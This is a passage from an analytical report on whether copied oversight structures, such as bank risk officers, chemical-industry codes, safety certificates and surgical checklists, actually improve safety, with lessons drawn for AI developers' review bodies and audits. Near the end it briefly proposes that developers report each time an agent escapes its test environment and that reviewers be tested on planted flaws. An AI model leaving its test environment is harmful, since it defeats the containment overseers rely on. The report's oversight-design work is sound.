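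NASA's experience is more encouraging, since its second attempt worked better than its first. After losing a crew in 1986, it set up the recommended safety office but didn't give it the authority and money meant to go with it. It gave engineers real control over waivers only after losing a second crew in 2003, and at least one serious objection then reached the agency's leadership.

### What the cases can't establish about cause

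The reforms made after Columbia may have saved lives, but the shuttle flew too few times afterward to tell. It made 22 more flights without losing a crew. Up to and including Columbia's last flight, it had flown 113 times, with two losses. If each later flight had still had a 2-in-113 chance of disaster, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 68%. It would have taken 168 safe flights to bring that chance down to 5%, and the shuttle made only 135 flights in its whole history.

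NASA also changed many things at once. It redesigned parts of the fuel tank, inspected the shuttle's heat shield in orbit and planned for crews to shelter in the space station. Any of these might have done more good than the technical authority. INPO's effect is hard to isolate for the same reason, because American nuclear plants became more reliable after 1979 while the regulator was tightening its rules and operators were gaining experience.

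The Nimrod case shows that a safety case can miss a fatal danger that was there to be found, but it doesn't show how often safety cases succeed. If a good one led an engineer to insulate a hot duct, outsiders would probably never hear of it. Investigators also know the outcome when they judge earlier decisions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board acknowledged that it was looking at the foam strikes in hindsight. Foam stood out to its members among more than 5,000 hazards because it had destroyed a shuttle. Managers before the accident had the same list without that knowledge, and even different managers with a much better safety office might have picked another hazard.

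## Statistical studies of organisations that adopted oversight structures

Statistical studies can include organisations where nothing went wrong, which accident investigators rarely examine because they start from a disaster. With records on a hundred banks or several thousand chemical plants, a researcher can compare the results of those that adopted an oversight structure with the results of those that didn't.

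The main difficulty with these studies is that organisations usually choose whether to adopt an oversight structure. Suppose a safety certificate has no effect, careful workplaces have four injuries a year per 100 workers, and careless ones have eight. If 80% of the workplaces that buy the certificate are careful, compared with 40% of the rest, the certified workplaces will average 4.8 injuries and the others 6.4. The certificate will appear to prevent a quarter of the injuries at workplaces that buy it. This selection effect can also make a useful structure look harmful, if the worst workplaces adopt it under pressure from customers or regulators.

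Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing similar organisations, following each one over time, or using a change in the rules that individual managers didn't choose. None of these methods removes it completely.

### Chief risk officers at banks

Around the turn of the century, American regulators introduced policies to control the risks that banks took. Many banks appointed a chief risk officer, a senior executive who oversees risk across the whole bank. These banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives then rose sharply. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as whether a company repays its loans.

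Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, examined whether the new chief risk officers had contributed to this growth. They studied derivatives at the 157 largest American banks, according to a summary by the software vendor Ncontracts, *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017). Banks with a chief risk officer were far more likely to be overexposed to the riskiest new derivatives.

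Dobbin and his co-authors propose two mechanisms. One is that the risk experts arrived with their own aim, to maximise risk-adjusted returns, the profit a bank earns for each dollar it puts at risk. Suppose one trading desk earns $10 million with $50 million at risk, and another could earn $30 million with $100 million at risk. An officer who wants to limit losses will prefer the first desk, but one who wants the best ratio will prefer the second, although the bank could lose twice as much there. New derivatives look especially good on this measure because nobody has seen them fail and their risk may be underestimated.

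Pernell explains in an American Sociological Association press release that these officers set out to shrink banks' safety margins because they reasoned that the margins "didn't serve shareholders". They saw derivatives as a way to bring risk up to the permitted limit.

The other mechanism is organisational licensing, in which appointing somebody to watch over risk makes everyone else feel free to worry less about it. In a University of Toronto account of the research, Pernell suggests that the appointment signalled to managers in other departments that somebody was already handling risk, so they had less reason to limit their own risk-taking. Schuett and colleagues had a similar worry about ethics boards but no measurements. The research on banks has some, although records of a bank's holdings can't show what its traders were thinking when they bought them.

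The main threat to a causal reading is that banks may have planned to trade derivatives before they hired risk officers. A bank that intends to expand into derivatives has good reason to hire a risk officer first, so the plan could explain both the hiring and the trading. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, American law has required the largest banks to have a chief risk officer, so an appointment is now much weaker evidence of a bank's intentions than it was when the banks that Pernell and colleagues studied could decide for themselves.

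The mechanisms also call for different remedies. If the problem is the officer's aim, the bank should judge the officer by losses avoided instead of return on risk. If the problem is licensing, even an excellent officer won't help unless the traders remain responsible for their own risks. An AI developer could easily have both problems. Its head of safety might take pride in getting each model as close as possible to a capability threshold without crossing it, while the engineers stop looking for hazards because the company now has a head of safety.

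### Small companies without an outside audit

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed American companies to report on their internal controls. These are the routines that keep their accounts accurate, such as a rule that the employee who orders supplies can't also approve the payment. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess the controls, and Section 404(b) requires an independent auditor to check that assessment. Small companies were temporarily exempt from the audit, and in July 2010 Congress made the exemption permanent for those with less than $75 million of publicly held shares (GAO, *Internal Controls*, 2013).

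This exemption let researchers study companies that have the form of a control system but no outside check on it. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated the exemption's benefits and costs from 2007 to 2014. They compared growth in audit fees at exempt and non-exempt companies and estimated that the exempt companies together saved $388 million. The fee data covered 2003 to 2014, according to freewritings.law (2018).

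The costs arose because some exempt companies reported that their controls were effective when they weren't. For example, a small manufacturer's only bookkeeper might be able to both add a supplier to the system and pay it. The managers review their own controls, find nothing wrong and say so in the annual report. If the company had been audited, the auditor would have objected, investors would have asked questions, and the managers would probably have split the job between two people. Ge and colleagues estimate that companies in this position lost $719 million in operating performance because they didn't fix their controls.

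They also estimate that the companies' failure to disclose bad controls delayed a $935 million fall in their market value. This shouldn't be added to the $719 million, which is the loss from worse business results. The delay meant that people who bought shares in the meantime paid too much, and the sellers gained. The $719 million alone is nearly twice what the companies saved in fees.

The weak point in this calculation is that researchers cannot directly observe a hidden control problem at a company that had no audit, so they have to infer it from other signs. If they mistakenly pick out companies that were struggling for other reasons, such as a lost customer, they will attribute those companies' poor results to the missing audit.

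*Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* provides some evidence on the other side. It compares companies worth less than $150 million, some of which were exempt from the audit that the others had to have. Once the exempt companies had to publish their managers' own assessments, their risk of material misstatements fell by significantly more than it did at the others. Two common signs of manipulated earnings also fell more at the exempt companies.

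So merely having to write and sign a report seems to do some good. But the audited companies came under the act earlier and may have improved before the period compared, which would make the companies that started later look better. Both studies could also be right, because a manager's report may be better than no report, and an audit better still. This is mildly encouraging about published safety frameworks for AI, but it gives developers no reason to stop at publishing them.

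### Responsible Care before anyone checked it

The American chemical industry set up its Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public didn't distinguish much between Union Carbide and other chemical companies. The industry's trade association required its members to join the programme and accept ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

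The codes specified which procedures and specialists companies should have, but set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases". King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the assessment, but no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

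King and Lenox could measure the effect because American law makes chemical plants report their toxic emissions whether or not they belong to any programme. Their study, published in 2000, covers 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

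Members' scores improved more slowly than non-members' scores from 1990 to 1996. The estimated gap was small, at 0.045 a year at company level, or about a ninth of the standard deviation of yearly changes. It was statistically significant in the simpler analysis, but not when King and Lenox used fixed effects, which compare each company with itself over time and so remove lasting differences between companies. This method can estimate an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about claiming that the programme did harm, but they are more confident that it did no good.

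The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years. But after 1990 the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points at companies outside the programme and by only about two points at members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by directing critics' attention to the companies that hadn't joined. Members' customers, however, could presumably have concluded that members were the responsible ones.

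The companies that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than the others, and they also polluted more than similar companies. King and Lenox think a poor performer gains most from a programme that makes all its members look alike, which they call a "smoke screen". After an accident, membership offers the protection from blame that Meyer and Rowan described. A more innocent possibility is that members measured their emissions more carefully than other companies did, and so reported higher figures.

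Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, returned to the question with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They tried to remove the selection effect with instrumental variables, which must influence whether a company joins but have no other influence on a given plant's pollution. For these they used characteristics of the company's other plants. They estimated that the programme raised a plant's pollution intensity by 15.1%. The estimate would be unreliable if the same managers ran all of a company's plants in the same way, because the other plants' characteristics would reflect how this one was run. Still, a second team with a different method also found no benefit, which makes it less likely that King and Lenox's result came from one unlucky choice of measure.

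### Accidents, and the audits that came later

The same programme had a different result for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, examined work-related accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports its finding that members had significantly fewer of these accidents than non-members between 1988 and 2001. Li and colleagues estimated a similar model for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. The programme may have helped mainly in its early years, or the rest of the industry may have caught up.

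The difference between accidents and pollution makes sense given who is harmed. An explosion kills the company's own workers and destroys its own equipment, so a manager who learns from a competitor how to prevent one has good reason to do so. Much of the harm from pollution falls on people outside the company. A voluntary code may therefore spread useful advice among companies that already want the result without getting them to spend money on other people's safety.

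In 2005 the trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, made outside certification compulsory. Every member had to pass an audit by an accredited firm by the end of 2007, with renewal every three years. The requirement came close to a natural experiment because it applied to all members at once, whether or not they wanted it. Researchers could compare the change in members' results with the change at similar plants outside the programme, a method called difference-in-differences.

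*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2019), first circulated as a draft in 2013, covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li and colleagues studied accidents at 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010 and also found no significant effect.

Two features of the change may explain this. The auditors checked whether a company had a management system and could show progress, but they had no standard for an acceptable level of emissions. Vidovic and colleagues report that government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. Non-members had to obey those rules too, so the certificate may have added little to what every plant was already doing. An insignificant result also doesn't rule out a small improvement, which could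 be hidden by the large yearly swings in emissions that come from new equipment and maintenance.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits and that members' emissions of sulphur oxides have fallen by 45% since 2017. Without the figure for comparable non-members, readers can't tell how much of the fall Responsible Care caused. If AI developers publish only their own incident counts, readers won't be able to tell how much their review bodies helped either.

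### Workplaces with a safety certificate

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, and the basis for the current standard, ISO 45001. It required a workplace to have certain processes for finding and dealing with hazards. An outside certification body checked that the processes existed. Like Responsible Care, it set no maximum number of injuries.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certifiers' private records for 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The study included roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI, which sells such certificates. These workplaces already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones before they were certified, a selection effect like the one in the invented example.

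To separate this from any effect of the standard, Viswanathan and colleagues matched each certified workplace with similar uncertified ones and compared how their results changed. They estimated that certified workplaces had 20% fewer injuries and illnesses than their matches' records would have predicted, and 24% fewer cases serious enough that the worker had to change jobs or restrict duties. For example, if both workplaces started with ten injuries a year and the uncertified one fell to seven and a half, a 20% reduction would put the certified one at six.

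Matching controls only for differences the researchers can observe. A new plant manager who cares about safety might seek the certificate and replace a dangerous machine in the same year, and any drop in injuries from replacing the machine would then look like an effect of the certificate. Employers also supply the injury records, and a certified workplace may become less willing to record minor injuries, such as a sprained wrist, because it wants to keep its certificate.

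A Danish study published in the same year, *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024), is less favourable. It followed 805 workplaces with certified systems and 12,297 matched workplaces without them from 2010 to 2018. The certified group's rate of severe accidents was already 14% lower than the matched group's two years before certification and was 15% lower three years afterwards, so the gap hardly changed.

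Dyreborg and colleagues give two possible reasons. The workplaces that applied may already have been safer, in which case the certificate only identified them. Or the workplaces may have become safer while preparing for the audit, in which case the standard improved safety before certification. A study that followed the same workplaces from five or six years before certification could distinguish between these explanations, since preparation wouldn't usually take that long.

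The American and Danish results are partly compatible, since one concerns mostly ordinary injuries and the other severe accidents, and the two countries' workplaces may have started from different levels of safety. But the Danish sample had more certified workplaces, and its evidence on timing is hard to reconcile with a large benefit that begins at certification. Dyreborg and co-authors note elsewhere that some studies of certified systems found fewer fines after inspections, while others found no effect on accidents. Both findings would follow if certified workplaces kept better paperwork but were no safer.

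### Whether outside certification explains the difference

The workplace standard, which outsiders checked, did better than Responsible Care, but the checking may not be the reason. The table shows the main results.

| Study | Outside certification | Outcome | Result for members or certified workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | None | Toxic emissions | No faster improvement, possibly slower |
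| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | None | Serious accidents | Fewer than non-members |
| *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* | Compulsory from 2005 | Toxic emissions | No discernible effect |
| Li and colleagues | Compulsory from 2005 | Accidents | No significant effect |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Yes | Injuries and illnesses | 20% fewer |
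| Dyreborg and colleagues | Yes | Severe accidents | No further fall after certification |

Certified schemes did not consistently produce better results than uncertified ones. Responsible Care appears to have reduced accidents without certification, and it showed no improvement after certification was added. Only one of the two studies of certified workplaces found a benefit. The results for Responsible Care after 2005 deserve the most weight, because they compare a scheme with and without outside auditors while most of its other features stayed the same. Comparing Responsible Care with OHSAS 18001 is less informative, because the industry, the outcome and the kind of company also differ.

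Studies of ISO 14001, a certified standard for environmental management, are a little more favourable to auditors. Vidovic and colleagues describe two careful studies which found that certified plants cut their pollution more than others did, and a third which found no connection between certification and lower emissions. They also cite research by Michael Russo, which found that early adopters had lower emissions and that emissions fell further the longer a plant had held its certificate. His findings could mean that late adopters benefit less, that a copied structure improves with age, or both.

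The reasons for joining probably explain some of what certification doesn't. Chemical companies had to accept Responsible Care to belong to their trade association, which also lobbied for them, so many members may have had little interest in the codes. A factory that pays for a safety certificate has usually decided to improve safety, or has customers who insist on it. The factory's auditor is checking a system that somebody inside wants to work. This would also explain the Danish result, since people who want safer workplaces can start improving them before they get the certificate.

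### Early and late adopters in American hospitals

*Customization or conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) looked more directly at why organisations adopt a practice. It studied total quality management, a method that spread from manufacturing to hospitals. Staff form teams, collect data on a problem, look for its cause and change how they work. For example, a team might find that patients wait too long for test results because the laboratory collects samples only twice a day.

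*Customization Or Conformity?* uses surveys and archival records from more than 2,700 American hospitals to examine how adopting total quality management was related to their efficiency and their legitimacy, meaning how far others regarded them as proper, well-run institutions. Early adopters adapted the method to their own needs and gained efficiency. Later adopters gained legitimacy by using the standard version that had by then become expected.

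The theory of isomorphism predicts this pattern, and the sample is large enough to be taken seriously. A hospital that adopts the method to fix a problem in its laboratory can check whether the laboratory improves, but one that adopts it because every other hospital has can check only whether it now resembles them. The finding also counts against Winter and Szulanski's advice to copy exactly, though not decisively, because they recommended copying a working original and the late hospitals seem to have copied a general description of what such a programme should contain.

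The hospitals weren't assigned to adopt the method early or late, so something else may explain both the timing and the result. Hospitals with energetic managers may have adopted early, adapted the method sensibly and become more efficient. They might have done well with almost any method. Late adopters may also have had fewer easy savings left, if they had already picked up the best ideas informally from their neighbours.

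It is also unclear how much the late adopters missed. *Total quality management* (1995), a review of the hospital literature, found little evidence for supporters' claims about costs, quality and patient satisfaction. Alexander (2006) still wrote that the effectiveness of hospitals' quality programmes "remains to be documented". Greater efficiency doesn't necessarily make a hospital safer, so the early adopters' advantage may have meant little to patients.

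### One proposal before two committees

All these studies compare how well organisations do with and without a structure. In *Reliability of Protocol Reviews for Animal Research* (2001), Scott Plous and Harold Herzog tested whether two committees of the same kind would make the same decision. American universities need a committee's approval for most experiments on animals, and the committees work under the same national rules. Plous and Herzog took 150 proposals that committees at 50 universities and colleges had already reviewed, removed the identifying details, and sent each proposal to a second committee.

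The two committees agreed no more often than they would have by chance. Chance agreement means that knowing one committee's decision doesn't help in guessing the other's. Committees can agree more than half the time by chance. If each approved 80% of proposals by drawing lots, both would approve 64% and both would reject 4%, so they would agree on 68%.

The design has a great advantage over the studies of adopters because both committees judged the same proposal, so differences in proposal quality can't explain their disagreement. But the conditions weren't identical. The first committee could have known the researchers and their laboratory, while the second had only the documents, and its verdict would have no practical effect. A committee might reasonably be stricter with researchers it doesn't know and can't contact.

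Plous and Herzog measured how consistently committees judged proposals, not how well they protected animals. Two committees that approve everything will agree perfectly and protect no animals. When two committees disagree, one of them may be right, and the animals in its care are then better off than they would be with no committee. But if the verdict depends so heavily on which committee reads the proposal, the committees share a set of rules without sharing a standard of judgement. A university that copied another's committee in every formal respect could not have been sure of getting similar decisions.

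AI developers could run the same test. Two companies could each take ten old release files, remove the trade secrets and the model's name, and ask the other's advisory group what it would have recommended. Some disagreement would be healthy, because the companies have different policies. But if one group wanted stronger protections on a model that the other had approved without comment, both would have a specific difference to discuss.

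### Audit, sanctions and reasons for adopting

The case for outside audits is strongest when the auditor can compare a claim with a clear standard and someone has a reason to act on the result. Financial auditors know fairly well what a sound payment system looks like, and investors can sell their shares if they read that a company lacks one. Responsible Care's auditors had a vaguer standard, and few outsiders were waiting for their findings. AI auditors are closer to the position of Responsible Care's auditors, because experts don't yet agree on what adequate control of a highly capable model looks like, and the White House accord doesn't require companies to publish the auditor's conclusions.

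The evidence on sanctions is thinner than the studies' titles suggest. Responsible Care had almost no sanctions when King and Lenox studied it, and it didn't work on pollution, but none of these studies follows a scheme before and after it acquired real penalties. King and Lenox base their conclusion mainly on a contrast with the nuclear industry's INPO, which had a regulator behind it. The comparison is reasonable but covers only two industries. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later wrote that effective programmes rely on pressure from nongovernmental organisations or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. The 2005 change added these checks, but the worst penalty for failing one was still the loss of a voluntary membership.

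An organisation's reasons for adopting an oversight structure matter in nearly every study, but they are also the hardest thing to measure. They explain why a certificate can identify safe workplaces without making them safer, and why a hospital that adopts a structure late might gain only a good reputation. The six companies that signed the accord had mixed reasons. All six accepted the same text on the same day with the president watching, which put them under very strong pressure to conform. But some already had similar structures, presumably for other reasons. The studies suggest that these older structures will work better than those created to meet the accord's deadlines.

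This expectation is not a finding about AI. Westphal and colleagues studied 2,700 hospitals, but there are only about a dozen frontier developers. Suppose three of six developers hire strict auditors, three hire lenient ones, and the three with strict auditors have the best safety records. If the auditors made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in 20, and three companies on each side cannot produce a clearer result. Counting releases instead of companies gives more data, but ten releases from one developer share the same managers, so they provide much less information than one release from each of ten developers.

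The companies also lack a common measure of harm. King and Lenox could do their study because every chemical plant above a certain size had to report the same emissions in the same units, and they thought such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers choose most of what they disclose about failures in testing. If they all had to report, for example, each time an agent left its test environment, using a shared definition of leaving, researchers could start to compare companies with different review bodies. They would face a familiar problem at first, because the developer with the best monitoring would probably report the most escapes.

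A cheaper option, from GAO's report on small companies, is to require companies to disclose whether they had an outside audit. AI developers should also disclose what the auditor examined. Investors and government customers could then at least distinguish developers whose auditors tested the safeguards from those whose auditors only read meeting minutes.

The accord's deadlines apply to all six signatories at once, which makes comparison harder. If the companies had started a few months apart, researchers could have compared those that had begun with those that hadn't. A single developer can still run its own comparison. It could pick half of its model updates at random, give reviewers the test results for those a week earlier than usual, and plant the same number of flaws in each half. If reviewers caught more of the planted flaws when they had the extra week, selection couldn't explain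 the difference, because the updates were chosen at random rather than by a manager.

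## Trials of safety practices copied between hospitals

Hospital researchers have studied for years whether safety practices still work when other hospitals copy them. They can compare patients before and after a hospital adopts a practice, or compare hospitals that adopted it with hospitals that didn't. In a few cases, researchers have chosen at random which hospitals would get the practice. Hospitals also count deaths and infections, so researchers can see whether the copied practice protected patients.

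Most of the practices are procedures or response teams, though, not review bodies. A surgical team can use a checklist several times a day and learn within a month how each patient did, while a review body may face a dangerous model only once in several years. Unlike staff using a checklist, a review body may also have to tell a chief executive to delay a launch. The hospital evidence is therefore mainly useful for judging whether staff do what a copied document describes, and whether it helps when they do.

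### A checklist in eight hospitals

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals, ranging from a university hospital in Seattle to a rural one in Tanzania. The surgical team goes through the checklist aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, staff confirm the patient's identity, the planned operation and any allergies. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon describes the steps that might go wrong, and the team checks that the patient has received any antibiotics they need within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the operating room, a nurse confirms the count of needles and sponges.

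Haynes and colleagues followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with any major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. They gave no confidence interval for the fall in deaths, but the rates imply only about 90 deaths across both periods, so the true fall in the death rate could plausibly be between about a fifth and two-thirds of its original level.

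The result also depended on where the hospitals were. Deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the four hospitals in poorer countries, and from 0.9% to 0.6% in the four in rich countries. The drop in rich countries could easily be due to chance, although complications there clearly fell.

The study had no control group. Haynes and colleagues argued that it took less than a year, too short for such a large change to happen by itself. That is reasonable, but at one hospital complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though staff carried out all six of the safety steps that the researchers measured for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist arrived. The benefit may have come from the introductions and briefings, which the researchers couldn't measure, or from something unrelated to the checklist.

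Every hospital in the study had a co-investigator who led the work and an administration that supported it. The lead researchers visited each site, and each local leader learned from the first round of data where the hospital was weak. Hospitals that later downloaded the checklist had none of this support.

### Ontario's mandate and South Carolina's volunteers

Ontario, Canada, required hospitals to adopt the surgical checklist, with limited training and support. Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant reduction in deaths three months after hospitals certified that they were complying. Their study covered 109,341 patients before the change and 106,360 after it, making it the largest of the 13 studies in the 2024 review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*.

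Ontario's result is strong evidence against a large benefit under the conditions there, but not against a small one, which the study had too few patients to detect reliably. Suppose 1% of Ontario's patients had died before the checklist. If deaths had then halved, as in the eight hospitals, about 550 fewer people would have died, a difference too large to miss. Ignoring differences between hospitals, a study of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 12% fall in deaths, but only about a 20% chance of detecting a 5% fall, which would still save 50 lives per 100,000 patients.

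The first study may also have overstated the fall in deaths. In a study with as few deaths as the eight-hospital one, a fall must be roughly a third or more to be statistically significant. If the checklist cuts deaths by 15%, a study of that size will either find nothing significant or report at least double the true effect. Researchers and journals are more interested in the second kind of result. Haynes and colleagues planned the size of their study around complications, so their figure for complications is less likely to be inflated than their figure for deaths.

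Ontario's surgical teams may also not have really used the checklist. Atul Gawande, a surgeon and co-author of the eight-hospital study, said in a press release carried by Medical Xpress (2017) that checklists won't save lives if teams treat them as "just ticking a box". He is very likely right, but a defender can say this about any checklist that disappoints. This explanation can be tested only if somebody watches the operations and records what the teams do. A hospital's certificate of compliance isn't enough, because a team would comply whether it stopped to think about the items or just mumbled through them.

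Gawande was commenting on a more favourable study from South Carolina. According to *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, the programme was voluntary and had twelve parts, and each hospital that joined formed a leadership team of clinicians and executives. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017), by Haynes and colleagues, compares the 14 hospitals that completed the programme with 44 that didn't. Between 2010 and 2013, deaths within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in the hospitals that completed it. In the others they went from 3.50% to 3.71%, a rise that chance could easily explain. After adjustment, the difference between the groups was 22%. The abstract gives no confidence interval, but its P value of 0.0021 implies one of roughly 9% to 33%.

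The two groups had similar death rates and trends before the programme began, so the comparison is much better than a simple before-and-after study. But hospitals chose whether to join, and the researchers grouped them by whether they finished. A hospital with a quarrelsome surgical department might drop out halfway and be counted in the comparison group, while a well-run one would finish and might have improved anyway.

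The results from Ontario and South Carolina may conflict less than they seem to. If all 58 hospitals in South Carolina had treated the same number of patients, the state's death rate would have been 3.47% in 2010 and 3.50% in 2013. A before-and-after study of the whole state, like the one Urbach and colleagues did of Ontario's hospitals, would have found no improvement, even if the checklist saved many lives in the 14 hospitals that took it seriously.

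Other studies of the checklist are just as mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 of them, including one that covered 426 sites in 28 European countries and found no clear relationship between patterns of checklist use and death rates in individual countries. *Pooled analysis of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist use and mortality* combines records on about 12,300 abdominal operations. When staff reported using the checklist, 5.3% of patients died within 30 days, compared with 7.1% when they didn't. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of death were 40% lower with the checklist, with an interval of 27% to 50%. However, a team rushing to save a dying patient may skip the checklist, and no adjustment can fully remove the resulting bias.

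### Infections in Michigan and England

Doctors in intensive care often put a tube called a central line into a large vein to give drugs. If bacteria get in with it, the patient can develop a dangerous blood infection. In 2004, intensive care units in Michigan began Keystone, a joint programme to prevent these infections. It promoted five simple practices: washing hands, cleaning the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, using full sterile coverings, avoiding the vein in the groin, and taking lines out as soon as possible.

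Pronovost and colleagues reported in *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (2006) that the mean rate across 103 units fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of central line use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. Their statistical model put the fall at 66%, with an interval of 50% to 77%. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* reports that the reduction lasted, with a mean of 1.1 after about three years in the 90 units still taking part.

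Michigan's programme had no control group either, and only 55 of the units supplied figures from before it began, according to NEJM Clinician. But a later trial outside Michigan assigned hospitals to the programme at random, and those that had it reduced infections faster than the general trend. The practice itself therefore has better support than the surgical checklist.

England's health service copied the programme from 2009 to 2011, aiming to equal Michigan's result. *Matching Michigan* (Bion, Richardson and colleagues, 2012) evaluated the copy. More than 200 units joined in four successive groups, so those still waiting could serve as a comparison. The first group began with 3.7 infections per 1,000 days. By the end, adult units averaged 1.48, a fall of 60% and almost exactly Michigan's figure.

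*Matching Michigan* concludes that the improvement was probably part of a wider trend across the health service. Infections were falling just as fast in the groups still waiting to start, and each new group started at about the level the previous group had reached with the programme's help. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, where the programme did not operate, also fell at the same rate. Without these comparisons, those two numbers would have made the copy look like a success.

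The waiting units weren't perfect controls, because their staff knew about the programme and some may have started early. Units also differed in how they detected and reported infections, as *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* notes. So the programme may have had a larger effect than the comparison suggests. The same trend raises a doubt about the Michigan result, because without waiting groups the researchers there couldn't have detected a similar trend.

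### What staff did differently under the same programme

While the English programme was running, researchers spent about 910 hours watching 19 intensive care units and interviewed 98 of their staff. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) grouped the 17 units that had joined the programme by how much staff credited it with changing their work. One unit had transformed its practice, five had strengthened what they were already doing, and 11 had changed little.

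Staff in the transformed unit didn't think they had a problem until they began counting infections and found that their rate was high. A young consultant (a senior hospital doctor) used the shock to change how everyone worked. He had a senior nurse watch each time a doctor inserted a line and interrupt if the doctor made a mistake. The consultants accepted this too, so that junior staff could see that the rules applied to everyone. The unit reported that its infections fell to zero. An unusually high rate would probably have come down somewhat anyway, but the observers saw the staff carry out the practices consistently.

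The leaders of the five strengthened units already wanted to improve, and they used the national programme to ask for money and to tell reluctant colleagues that good practice was now compulsory. One nurse called the programme "merely a hook" for things her unit had wanted to do anyway.

Elsewhere, units often adopted the programme formally but carried out little of it. Every unit was supposed to have a safety team of doctors, nurses and a senior executive, but one team only ever met by email, and many did little except produce infection figures. Eight of the 17 units understood that staff should use the checklist while inserting a line, instead of filling it in later as a record, and only two always used it that way. Some units dismissed a high infection rate as bad data. A junior doctor described wearing only gloves for protection when inserting lines, because the consultant in charge did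 it that way and would make life miserable for anyone who objected.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues classified the units by what staff credited to the programme, not by how safe the units were, so the 11 were not necessarily all failures. Some of them followed the five practices well, as did many English units by then, because the government had promoted the practices since 2007. In a typical month, almost two-thirds of the units in the programme had no infections. Staff in one unit crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". Like the late adopters of quality management among American hospitals, these units may have had few easy gains left.

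The observers also compared the copy with the original and found that the technical practices were nearly the same but the programmes were run differently. In Michigan, a respected university and the state's hospital association ran the programme, all the units met every six months, and infection specialists from outside the units were meant to report the figures. In England, a government agency ran it, each unit attended two training events and then hardly saw the others, and units decided for themselves how to collect the figures. Many staff in England resented the programme as one more order from above. The argument for exact replication requires copying a working example, whereas England copied many of the components but not the example itself.

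A weakness of this account is that its explanation of why the approach worked in Michigan was reconstructed afterwards, because nobody had observed the units there in the same way while their programme was running. Regular meetings between units may or may not have been essential. Bion was also a co-author of the observers' article while being senior clinical adviser to the programme they observed, although the article is hardly flattering to that programme.

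### Emergency teams and the MERIT trial

A randomised trial in Australian hospitals tested a copied structure, the medical emergency team. Patients who have a cardiac arrest on an ordinary ward have often been getting worse for hours. The team's staff are trained in intensive care and come to the bedside before an arrest happens. A nurse can call them as soon as a patient meets one of the hospital's criteria, such as a very fast pulse or very low blood pressure.

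In a trial known as MERIT, Hillman and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned 23 hospitals either to introduce a medical emergency team or to carry on as before. They counted cardiac arrests, unplanned admissions to intensive care and unexpected deaths, leaving out patients whom doctors had agreed not to resuscitate. According to *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*, a later analysis of the same data, researchers collected data for two months, hospitals trained their staff for four, and the teams then operated for six. The hospitals with teams did not do significantly better than the others.

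Random assignment removes the selection problem in the South Carolina study. But although the trial covered a great many patients, it included only 23 hospitals, which is a small sample because hospitals differ widely in how many of their patients deteriorate. An unusually bad winter at one hospital could hide a real benefit or make one appear where there was none.

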